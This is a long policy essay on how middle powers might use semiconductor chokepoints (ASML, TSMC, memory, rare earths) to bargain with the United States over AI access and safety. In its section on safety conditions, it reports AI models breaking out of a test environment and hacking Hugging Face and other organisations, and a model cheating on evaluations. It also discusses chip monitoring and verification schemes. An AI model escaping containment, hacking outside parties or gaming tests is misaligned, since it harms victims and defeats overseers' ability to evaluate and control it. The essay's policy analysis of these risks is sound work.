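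Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego. A laser from the German company Trumpf heats droplets of tin to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, which makes them give off the light. Air and glass would absorb it, so it travels through a vacuum and bounces off mirrors that only Zeiss, another German company, can make. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study by a Harvard researcher who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that ASML produces about 70 EUV machines a year.

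| Stage | Main holders | Share of world market | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None on sale |
| All lithography machines | ASML | 94% | Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | None |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 70% | Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 62% and 17% | Micron (US), 21% |
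| Photoresist | Several Japanese companies | about 90% | DuPont (US), Korean makers |
| Coating and developing machines | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | about 90% | Screen (Japan), Semes (South Korea) |
| Rare-earth refining | China | over 90% | Small producers elsewhere |

The 94% figure is a JPMorgan estimate for 2025, cited in 虎嗅网's *欧洲做得出光刻机，为什么做不出与中美抗衡的大模型平台？* (2026), which also reports that customers have booked ASML's EUV capacity into 2027. The TSMC and memory shares are from the market researchers TrendForce and Counterpoint, for the second quarter of 2025. Memory shares change quickly, and Samsung has since been trying to win back customers. The Japanese figures are rough industry estimates.

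If South Korea stopped selling HBM, American buyers could still get it from Micron, which has a fifth of the market. The cutoff would hold back most AI chip production until Micron expanded, and a new memory plant takes two years or more to build. Nobody could replace the Dutch company ASML that quickly. However, ASML can't build EUV machines without Zeiss and Trumpf in Germany and Cymer in the United States, so either of those countries could also stop EUV production.

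### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in a 2019 article how governments can use such positions against one another. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers connect to whatever is already best connected, so trade makes countries depend on each other less equally than economists had often expected. A government with legal authority over a hub can then coerce everyone who needs it, which Farrell and Newman called weaponised interdependence.

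It can do this in two ways. Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect" is the ability to watch what passes through a hub. After the September 2001 attacks, for example, the United States used records from SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system for banks, to trace terrorist funds. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to shut others out, as when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. The United States has used both in the chip industry. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked TSMC, Samsung and others for data on their customers and inventories, and a year later it restricted China's access to chips.

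Most of Farrell and Newman's examples involve the United States, which has a huge market and many other ways to punish a government that resists. It is less clear that a country with one strong company and few other means of pressure can do the same.

### What turns a market share into leverage

A supplier's leverage depends first on how long a customer would need to replace it. ASML and its partners spent more than twenty years and tens of billions of dollars on EUV before factories used it for mass production. Having a machine to copy would not necessarily help much, because much of the skill is in people. ASML's engineers work alongside its machines and learn some repairs only by doing them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected an EUV machine had reached China. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli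 and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to discuss how far copying can go. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

The government must also be legally able to withhold the product. ASML needs an export licence to ship an EUV machine to Taiwan, so Dutch ministers can block the shipment. But ASML uses EUV technology under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and Washington could also claim authority over the machines through its foreign direct product rule. The company might also resist its own government. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned the European Union in June not to intervene directly in chip supply, according to TechNews' *ASML 執行長籲歐盟停止「官僚干預」，扶植本土冠軍企業才是解方* (2026).

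Withholding a product hurts the seller as well. ASML said it sold nothing in Europe in 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026*), so an embargo would hit its only customers. The buyer's government can also retaliate in other areas, such as tariffs or intelligence sharing. The Netherlands is exposed to China as well as to the United States. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would in effect stop ASML from selling new machines to China or servicing old ones. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects that Beijing might punish the Netherlands as a warning to others if ASML complied. Dutch diplomats and even the royal family have lobbied against the bill instead of making threats, which suggests that the government may not be confident in its leverage.

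How much unity matters depends on where the suppliers are in the chain. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all make HBM, so all three would have to stop supplying it to cut it off completely. ASML and TSMC work at different stages, so either could halt advanced chip production on its own and would need allies mainly to share the losses from retaliation. After the Fable suspension, the investor Judith Dada proposed a coalition that would combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory and Japanese equipment with Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, thinks such a group could withstand more pressure than any one member, but warns that Washington might pick off its members one by one. There is some reason to expect this, since most American allies said nothing when the United States put 50% tariffs on Brazil in 2025 (Taipei Times opinion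 article, 2026).

### ASML in the negotiations of 2022–2024

Dylan tested the idea of chokepoint leverage by interviewing senior former American and Dutch officials about the talks over ASML's sales to China. The Netherlands seemed to have gained from the talks. Washington restricted its own toolmakers first, which one official publicly called a "down payment" to bring allies along. ASML also kept shipping older lithography machines to China through 2023, when China's share of its sales rose to 29%, from 14% the year before.

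The interviews suggest that the Dutch had less influence than this implies. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Netherlands revoked some licences in January 2024 after the Americans learned how many machines ASML was shipping. Former American officials said they could have imposed their own rules from the start. They held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted allies to cooperate voluntarily. None of them gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

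Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace the product, would lose more than the middle power if supplies stopped, and could not force the middle power to give in by escalating. The evidence is limited because former officials may prefer to remember their restraint as generosity, and because the Dutch never threatened to withhold anything. The case therefore shows that a chokepoint had little effect when its holder made no threat, but it can't show how Washington would have reacted to a threat.

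### Stock and flow

Chips in a data centre keep working after deliveries stop. Suppose a buyer's compute doubles every year and a supplier cuts the buyer off at 100 units. A year later the buyer still has 100 units, half of the 200 it would otherwise have had. If its compute had been doubling every nine months, close to the recent pace, those 100 units would be about 40% of what it would otherwise have had.

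Withholding lithography machines takes longer to have an effect. A chipmaker needs months to install and test a new EUV machine, each wafer then spends several months in the factory, and the finished chips must be packaged and installed in a data centre. If these steps take one year in total, withholding machines does not affect the supply of installed chips for the first year. After that, the chipmaker's yearly output stops growing but does not fall, because its existing machines keep working.

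| Years after cut-off | Compute without a cut-off | If chip deliveries stop | If machine deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 800 | 100 | 400 |

In this example, a machine embargo takes three years to do what a chip embargo does in one. It could take longer in practice, because better designs get more compute from each wafer and TSMC could switch capacity from phone chips to AI chips. The Netherlands could shorten the delay by also stopping repairs and shipments of spare parts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. A Japanese embargo on photoresist would also work faster than an embargo on new machines, because factories use photoresist every day and can store it only for a limited time.

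The United States would not quickly lose its lead in compute even if chip deliveries to it stopped completely. If it had 72% of the world's compute and got no new chips for a year while everyone else doubled their compute, it would still have 56%.

The effect of an export ban also depends on which country it targets. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, Boekestijn (2026) proposes that Europe stop sending ASML machines to the United States unless Europe gets access to advanced American models, and talk to China if that fails. Such a ban would hurt Intel, Micron and the factories TSMC runs in Arizona. But TSMC still makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so the Netherlands would have to stop supplying Taiwan to slow Nvidia down much.

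### How past cut-offs went

In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea, including photoresist and the hydrogen fluoride that chipmakers use for etching and cleaning. Tokyo cited security, but the two countries were also arguing over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had forced to work before and during the Second World War. Hydrogen fluoride shipments almost stopped for a time. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running with stocks, materials from other suppliers and the shipments that Japan soon began to license. South Korea paid to develop domestic production, and within two years its imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan had fallen by more than 80%. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to compensate the workers from a Korean fund. Tokyo got much of what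 it wanted after nearly four years, but probably more because the government in Seoul had changed than because of the controls.

China got results much faster in 2025. In April, after new American tariffs, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths used in strong magnets and other products. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week. By July, as part of a deal to restore rare earth supplies, Washington had lifted its new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. In October, Beijing announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products containing Chinese ones. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff but dropped the threat three weeks later, when China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries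 of blacklisted companies.

Beijing has maintained the threat of export controls. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of its new rare-earth controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licence requirement from April 2025 remains in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though not for military buyers, until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The Pentagon has bought a stake in the American rare-earth producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price, which should weaken China's leverage over time.

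The Nexperia dispute showed that a chokepoint does not have to involve advanced technology. Nexperia is a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars, many of which cost a few cents. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block its major decisions, fearing that its owner would move technology and production abroad. Four days later China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of its chips. Carmakers had few approved substitutes, and Honda stopped a factory in Mexico. China began allowing civilian exports again in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

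Taiwan tried something similar against South Africa, which wanted to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital, Pretoria. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on exports of 47 chip products to the country. It suspended them two days later, before they took effect, saying South Africa had asked for talks. The threat got South Africa to negotiate but did not immediately reverse South Africa's decision about the office.

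China's success is a poor guide to what the Netherlands could do. Beijing controls its exporters more tightly, has a large home market, and was willing to accept heavy tariffs. It also withheld parts and materials that factories use up in weeks, whereas a lithography machine lasts many years. In none of these cases did an American ally try to coerce Washington.

### Data centres in return for access

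A middle power can also offer something that American companies want. Leicht proposes that allies provide fast approval and cheap energy for American data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier AI. If a company broke the contract, the host country could cut off the power. If Washington ordered the company to restrict access, the company would have its own reasons to lobby for an exception. Chatham House similarly recommends that countries with a strong position in the supply chain trade their specialised products for long-term access to models or compute.

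In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested asking for "access parity", meaning a model goes on sale in the host country whenever it goes on sale in the United States. He would rather negotiate with companies than with the US government, which tends to bring other disputes into the talks. In December 2025, for example, American officials brought up food standards while discussing a technology agreement with Britain.

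A data centre gives its host more immediate leverage than a lithography machine does, because cutting the power takes effect at once. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $1.2 billion if the host switched it off for 19 days, the length of the June suspension. But the host would also lose any services that ran there, and other investors might stay away.

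Few middle powers can build quickly enough to make the offer attractive. Leicht thinks a company would want a large site within about 18 to 24 months, which rules out slow builders such as Germany and South Korea. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that even Britain would need 34 months. Leicht said in June that no existing deal guaranteed access in this way. The UAE had to work hard just to get permission to import chips, and Norway negotiated its data centre before access became an urgent concern.

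A promise of access parity might not have helped in June. Leicht notes that the suspension would not have broken it, since Americans lost access too. A company able to check nationality could have kept serving Americans while allies were cut off. That would have broken the promise, but commercial contracts often excuse a company that is obeying its own government. Leicht presents parity mainly as protection against commercial discrimination. For the most sensitive models, he thinks allies would also have to meet American security standards and limit their ties to China.

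Leicht used to be more sceptical of data centres, and in *Datacenter Delusions* (2025) he questioned whether the UAE or any other country could become an "AI oil state". His more recent proposal, *The Alliance Engine*, would also combine American models with European factories and industrial data. Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, quotes it at length to attack it. She argues that whoever controls the combined system will take most of the profit, and that Europe has already lost this contest once, in cloud computing. In her view, the plan means "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She wants Europe to build its own stack, from computing infrastructure upwards.

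Caffarra and Silicon Continent disagree mostly about whether the developer or the manufacturer would find it harder to leave. An American developer can replace one European manufacturer with another, but a manufacturer that has rebuilt its production around one model may need years to switch. It also can't take back what the developer has learned from its data. This supports Caffarra's view, at least for contracts that let the developer train on that data. But if competition between models stays as intense as Silicon Continent predicts, a manufacturer that kept its data and could run several models would be in a much better position.

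### Pressure or restraint

The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) proposes that Europe use its chokepoints to deter both the United States and China, while also offering to cooperate. Brookings warns against using them to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It hopes both sides will show restraint because they need each other.

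In Dylan's interviews, American officials knew how much they needed ASML but did not worry about Dutch retaliation, which suggests that holding a chokepoint is not enough to deter pressure. Using one can also weaken it, as when Japan gave South Korea a reason to find other suppliers. A threat would make most sense in response to a serious cut-off, with a limited demand such as restoring access, and from a group that could withstand retaliation.

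Brookings recommends that middle powers prepare for American pressure by diversifying their suppliers and stockpiling AI chips. Large stockpiles would be expensive. A group that doubles its compute every year would need to store as many chips as it already uses to keep up that pace through a year without deliveries, and the stored chips would lose value as better ones came out.

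## Making AI safety a condition of supply

Guaranteed access to a frontier model gives a country no say in how the developer builds it. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) illustrates this with the events of last summer, which revealed risks that European access did nothing to reduce. In July, just after Europe regained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Anthropic checked its past tests and found three cases in which its models had hacked into outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute also reported alarming behaviour by Mythos 5 during cyber testing.

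A country that controls a chokepoint in the chip supply chain could in principle bargain over safety as well as access. It could let its companies supply chipmaking machines, memory or chips only to buyers that follow certain rules when training and testing AI.

### What a supplier could ask for

The mildest condition is outside testing. The American executive order of June asks developers to let government agencies test new models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Suppliers could ask for their own institutes to take part, but the tests may not give reliable results. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that one OpenAI model cheated so much that METR, an independent evaluator, could not reliably measure its abilities.

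Suppliers could also require developers to report large training runs in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that an independent assessor review any run above a set amount of compute before it starts. A fixed threshold would quickly go out of date. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* estimates that each year better training methods triple what developers get from each unit of compute. At that rate, a run that needs 100 units today would need about 11 in two years and could fall below the threshold.

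Checks on chips depend less on the developer's honesty. Belfield would start with a registry of advanced chips, which would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A trusted server can confirm a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Chips could also be designed to need a regularly renewed certificate to keep working at full speed. Whoever issued the certificates could then switch off data centres around the world, and Washington is unlikely to give a foreign government that power over American data centres.

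Limits on automated AI research would be the hardest to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes restricting dangerous research and keeping AI chips in monitored facilities. But a company can use the same model on the same chips to write payroll software or to improve the model's successor. To tell which, an inspector would have to see the work itself, which is the company's most valuable secret.

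| Condition | Who could verify it | What a breach could trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | AI safety institutes in several countries | A halt to new deliveries until testers get access |
| Reports of large training runs | An international agency that compares them with chip and electricity records | An inspection, then a halt to deliveries |
| Location and usage checks | Chip makers and auditors, using a shared registry | Loss of the chip's certificate |
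| Limits on automated AI research | Inspectors in monitored data centres | Sanctions and, in MIRI's draft, attacks on the facility as a last resort |

Governments have not agreed on any of these triggers. Some come from the proposals, and the others are things a supplier could do.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's AI, technically capable middle powers can certify and audit it for them. But a government that can also cut off supplies would find it harder to look neutral. Singapore would be a more convincing inspector than the Netherlands because it has no comparable control over chipmaking.

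Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that combines several of these checks. It is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits exports of nuclear material to states without safeguards. Members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant. Only five exporters would be essential: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Because chips go out of date quickly, buyers would have to stay compliant to get the next generation.

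Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would encourage smuggling, and that buyers such as the UAE might resent it as a new hierarchy. The scheme is also designed for a group that includes the United States. The other four exporters would have to act without the United States if they wanted to impose the same conditions on American companies.

### What governments have done so far

No government appears to have made AI safety a condition of supplying chips or chipmaking equipment. American export controls mainly target China. When the Commerce Department authorised exports of Nvidia chips to G42 and Humain in November 2025, it added security and reporting requirements, but these were meant to protect the technology rather than make models safer.

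The Dutch government has come closest to threatening to use its leverage, in the dispute over the MATCH Act. In June its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, joined Pax Silica in Washington while the government was lobbying there against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the bill passes, the government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report relayed by Ma (2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). Dutch MPs have since warned Congress directly (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). The dispute is about ASML's freedom to sell to China,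 and none of these reports mentions a demand for safer AI.

The European Union has instead made safety a condition of access to its market. Its AI Act contains the first binding rules aimed at frontier AI companies, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. Companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market must test them for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover and lets the European Commission order a model off the market.

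Blocking a model would deprive European customers of it, whereas withholding chipmaking equipment would mainly cost the equipment maker sales. The Act also applies when a company puts a model on the market, so it largely doesn't cover a model that the company uses only for its own research. Conditions on chips could cover such a model, which matters if the greatest danger comes from AI that automates AI research inside a company.

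Leicht doubts that market access still gives the Union much influence. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he calls the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice an effective tool, but expects developers to enlist the US government against any requirement that becomes burdensome. He thinks such laws work best the first time, when officials can negotiate them quietly, but AI now gets far too much public attention for that.

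### A treaty against superintelligence

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, who work with the AI safety groups Conjecture and ControlAI, want middle powers to go much further. As an alternative to the Vassal's Wager, they propose a treaty to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

Members of the treaty would accept inspections and limits on AI development, such as those in the MIRI agreement. The treaty adds trade restrictions to press other states to join. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. The proposal cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents for these restrictions.

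If a non-member continued dangerous research, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut off all economic ties. The treaty would specify in advance which research triggers which penalty. All members would act together so that the target could not easily retaliate against just one. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to use force in self-defence.

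Under the proposal, the treaty would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, governments could show that they were willing to take part without having to confront a superpower. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow. Each superpower could eventually hurt its rival by joining, and the hope is that this would turn their race into cooperation.

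The population requirement is much harder for rich countries to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce about 30% of world output at market exchange rates, but have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India or several other large countries to join them. The most likely candidates already have ties to one superpower or the other. India has joined the US-led Pax Silica, and Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan helped found China's AI organisation.

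The formula also does not account for chokepoints. India, Britain, France, Italy, Brazil, Canada, Spain, Australia, Mexico and Indonesia could probably meet both requirements without the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. Such a coalition would have many customers but little control over the supply of chips.

### Would the penalties work?

The treaty is based on the same winner-takes-all premise as the Vassal's Wager, and such extreme penalties are harder to justify without that premise. But the premise also makes the penalties less likely to deter, because a state that expects total victory can put up with years of sanctions to get it.

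A rough calculation shows the problem. Suppose that stopping would avert the danger, and let *q* be the leader's chance of winning, *V* the value of victory, *S* the cost of the penalties, *p* the chance that racing ends in catastrophe and *C* the cost of that catastrophe. The leader has reason to stop if

*S* + *p* × *C* > *q* × *V*

If isolation costs the leader 5% of GDP a year for three years, *S* is 0.15 years of GDP. If the leader sees a 50% chance of a victory worth ten years of GDP, the right side is 5 years of GDP, more than thirty times the cost of the sanctions. If it also values catastrophe at a loss of 100 years of GDP, it would stop without sanctions once it put the risk above 5%. Sanctions would lower that threshold to 4.85%.

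These numbers are invented, but changing the leader's estimate of the danger clearly has a far larger effect in this example than punishing the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar result using game theory. It finds that a moratorium is in a state's own interest once the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds the gain from supremacy.

Sanctions can matter when victory looks unlikely. If the leader put its chance of winning at 1%, the right side would be only 0.1, so the same sanctions would be enough even if it saw no risk of catastrophe. The treaty proposal accepts that timing is critical, and that complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. That is also when other governments are most likely to be frightened enough to impose it.

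An embargo that failed to deter a leader could still slow it, though better training methods would make up for some of the missing chips. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* adds that China's growing chip production will weaken suppliers' leverage over it, and that a state with the best AI may fear exclusion less because it can develop its own substitutes.

Members would also have to detect violations. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while running a secret biological weapons programme that employed about 40,000 people. Western intelligence learned the programme's true size only from defectors. IAPS is more optimistic about detection in AI. It expects a rapid takeoff to last months or years, long enough for China to notice one in the United States. But a coalition that needed six months to agree on and apply each of four penalties would take two years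 to apply them all.

The threat of force could itself start a war. The penalties escalate partly to avoid the all-or-nothing choice that nuclear threats leave. Publishing the limits makes an accidental breach less likely, but it also gives a superpower a reason to hide its research, protect its data centres and act against the coalition before the final stage.

The legal basis for using force is weak. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and some states also claim it against an attack that is about to happen. Training an AI model is neither, and members could not remove a non-member's legal protection by agreeing among themselves to treat it as an attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

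MIRI's *Summary* similarly describes a right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations if other methods fail. *Article XII*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, explicitly bases pre-emptive action on Article 51. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends threats to sabotage a superintelligence project as self-defence, in reply to RAND researchers who called them "unilateral and coercive". Whether sabotage is self-defence or coercion, a superpower that believed its project was legitimate would probably treat it as an attack.

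The coalition might also break up. Leicht calls the proposal admirably honest about what stopping superintelligence would take, but thinks members would have no safe way to back out and would find "great rewards for defection". Washington could offer one government chips, or threaten it with tariffs, to get it to leave. One of the treaty's drafters has acknowledged online that the first version did not deal with this pressure, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. The same drafter thinks the treaty would hold only if its members were convinced that even an American victory could end their independence.

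### Davidson's two stages

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects American companies to build superintelligence. He thinks middle powers should help the United States stay ahead of China in return for lasting access and protection. He does not recommend that they build frontier models themselves.

In the first stage, middle powers would try to stay economically and militarily relevant while AI improves rapidly. They would host data centres, build factories and robots, and invest in AI companies. They would insist on the same commercial terms as American customers get and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far outside current political debate.

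Later, middle powers might also demand kill switches on American data centres, to use if Washington withdrew access. Such a threat would expose both sides to accidents and hackers, and it would carry much the same risk of war as the treaty.

The second stage protects middle powers if that leverage runs out. They would first ask for a pause or slowdown. If Washington said no, they would demand that American superintelligence be built to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow much richer than everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might accept because it would give up only an option it does not need, in exchange for cooperation and less risk of war.

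To check that promise, other governments would first need to see the model's written rules and observe how the developer trained it. Their experts could then test whether it refused harmful orders, including disguised ones. They would also need proof that the tested model was the one the American government used. A hash, a short code calculated from all of a model's parameters, could show this, because changing any parameter would almost certainly change the code.

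None of this would stop the United States from retraining the model later or replacing it. Davidson says a binding promise would have to survive new laws, a more powerful AI and military attacks on the data centres that run the model. Verifying such a promise would be like predicting whether the model would win a civil war against the people and machines trying to overrule it.

A promise that strong would also be dangerous, because Americans might be unable to correct other flaws in the model. Davidson has suggested limiting the promise to two years, which could cover the fastest period of progress. After that, American AI might again depend on chips from US allies. In the meantime, middle powers could ask to see the rules for the US government's AI systems and argue that military AI should obey international law. These demands are modest enough to make now, and Davidson warns that middle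 powers will have less leverage the longer they wait.

### What safety would cost the supplier

A government has limited leverage, and if it uses it to demand safety, it may have too little left to secure access. Leicht thinks AI safety campaigners have damaged their standing by asking countries to use their leverage for the benefit of the rest of the world. The Netherlands, for example, produces about 1% of world GDP, so it would get about 1% of the benefits of safer AI if they were spread in proportion to GDP. Meanwhile, ASML would lose sales and Dutch exporters would bear much of any retaliation. A group of suppliers could share the losses, but each would still be tempted to let the others bear them.

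Outside testing largely avoids this conflict, because a government that tests a model before release also gets early access to it. The government's experts could use a model like Mythos to find flaws in their own country's software before attackers did. Limits on automated research offer no such immediate benefit and require much more of the leader.

Companies would resist any condition that reduced their sales, and the law might support them. European export rules allow a government to add its own controls for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government would have to show that unsafe AI threatened one of these, and probably explain why the danger justified stopping sales to an ally.

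Using a chokepoint also gives customers a reason to replace it, as Japan found with South Korea. Bennett School (2026) instead favours leverage based on mutual trust. How much a safety condition speeds up replacement depends on how heavily it burdens the buyer. An American company would probably accept a month of testing, since building a rival to ASML would be far harder. A ban on automated research could make the company lose the race, so it would have good reason to pay for a replacement or ask Washington to force the supplier to drop the condition.

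In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht describes export controls on ASML machines as an appealing "desperation move" for countries that expect to lose out from AI. Such a country has less to lose by withholding supply, so its threat to do so is more credible. But it would also have less reason to settle for safer AI when it could demand a halt to AI development.

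## Airbus, the European Space Agency and Concorde

Middle powers could also try to build a frontier model together instead of bargaining for access to American ones. Supporters often point to Airbus and the European Space Agency (ESA), through which European governments entered industries that the United States dominated. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the same period, flew well but lost a great deal of money. Both countries took part in all three projects, so nationality does not explain the different results.

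### How Airbus got started

In the mid-1960s, European aircraft makers had about 10% of the world market and three American companies had the rest, according to a company history by Airbus (2022). In September 1967 France, Britain and West Germany agreed to develop a large airliner, the A300. France and Britain would each do 37.5% of the work and West Germany 25%.

The plan nearly failed because of its engine. Rolls-Royce had promised to develop a new one but put its money into a different engine for the American manufacturer Lockheed. Roger Béteille, the French engineer who led the programme, also saw that European airlines thought 300 seats were too many. Airbus' *Trouble and strife* describes how he and a small team secretly designed a version with up to 250 seats, which could use existing engines. He chose one from the American company General Electric.

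Britain withdrew in 1969, partly because Rolls-Royce no longer had a role. Germany offered to pay up to half the cost if France did the same. It also lent money to the British company Hawker Siddeley, which stayed on as a subcontractor to make the wings.

France and Germany set up Airbus Industrie in December 1970, each holding half the shares. Spain joined a year later, and Britain returned in 1979 with 20%. National companies built the parts of the aircraft, but Airbus Industrie was responsible for the design, flight tests, sales and customer support. Béteille made English the working language and avoided metric measurements, because most airlines already flew American aircraft.

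The first customers were the partners' national airlines. Air France signed a letter of intent for six aircraft in September 1970, and Lufthansa then ordered three. These orders were far too small to sustain Airbus. From December 1975 it sold almost nothing for 18 months, and output fell to half an aircraft a month, according to Airbus' *Champagne…and drought*. Managers rejected calls to stop production because they thought that would put the company out of business.

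Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* (2025) recounts that Airbus won its first American customer, Eastern Airlines, in 1977 by lending it four aircraft for a dollar. Eastern ordered 23 the following year. Airbus had gone 18 months without sales before the offer, and a private company in that position could hardly have afforded to make it.

Even then, catching up took decades. In 1979 Airbus delivered 24 aircraft and Boeing delivered 286. American Compass (2023), a think tank that favours industrial policy, says Airbus first made an operating profit in 1990, while Works in Progress says it became profitable in the mid-1990s. In 2003, 33 years after its founding, Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time, by 305 to 281, according to DW's *EADS Returns to Profit* (2004).

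### Public loans and American engines

The partner governments lent Airbus much of the cost of developing each new aircraft. Airbus repaid these loans, called launch aid, through a royalty on each sale, so taxpayers bore much of the loss if an aircraft sold badly. A government could finance a joint AI developer in the same way, with a royalty on the use of its models.

Estimates of the subsidy differ because the two sides count different things. The US Trade Representative's account of a World Trade Organization ruling, *WTO Appellate Body Confirms U.S. Win in Airbus Case* (2011), puts illegal European subsidies at $18 billion. According to Flight International, Europe replied that Airbus had repaid over €7 billion since 1992, 40% more than it had received from EU governments in that time. Both claims can be true, since a loan below the market rate is a subsidy even if the borrower repays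 it. Europe also brought its own case over American aid to Boeing.

The dispute has continued even though Airbus no longer needs to catch up. A truce in 2021 suspended tariffs on about $11.5 billion of goods. In October 2026 the US trade representative warned that a $3.4 billion loan to Airbus from the European Investment Bank might break the truce (Rogelberg, 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*). Governments that subsidise a rival to American AI companies can expect similar complaints, probably much sooner.

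Airbus never tried to do without American suppliers. About a third of the A300's value came from parts made in the United States, a point Airbus salespeople stressed to American airlines. General Electric gained from every A300 that used its engines, so it had good reason to help a competitor of Boeing.

The American government was more cautious. In 1972 it stopped General Electric from sharing the core of a new engine with the French company Snecma, because the core came from the B-1 bomber's engine. In 1973, after President Nixon had met the French president, Georges Pompidou, it gave permission on condition that General Electric built the core in the United States and shipped it sealed. That engine, the CFM56, later powered much of Airbus's best-selling A320 family. A joint AI developer would depend on Nvidia in much the same way, because the American government may object to sales that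 Nvidia wants to make. But an airline can fly an engine for decades after buying it, whereas an AI developer needs better chips every year or two.

### The entry game

In the early 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed how a subsidy could help a country take an industry from a foreign rival. Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, illustrated their argument with invented figures for Boeing and Airbus. In his example, the world market has room for only one profitable maker of a new aircraft. Each company decides whether to build the aircraft, and Boeing's head start lets it commit first.

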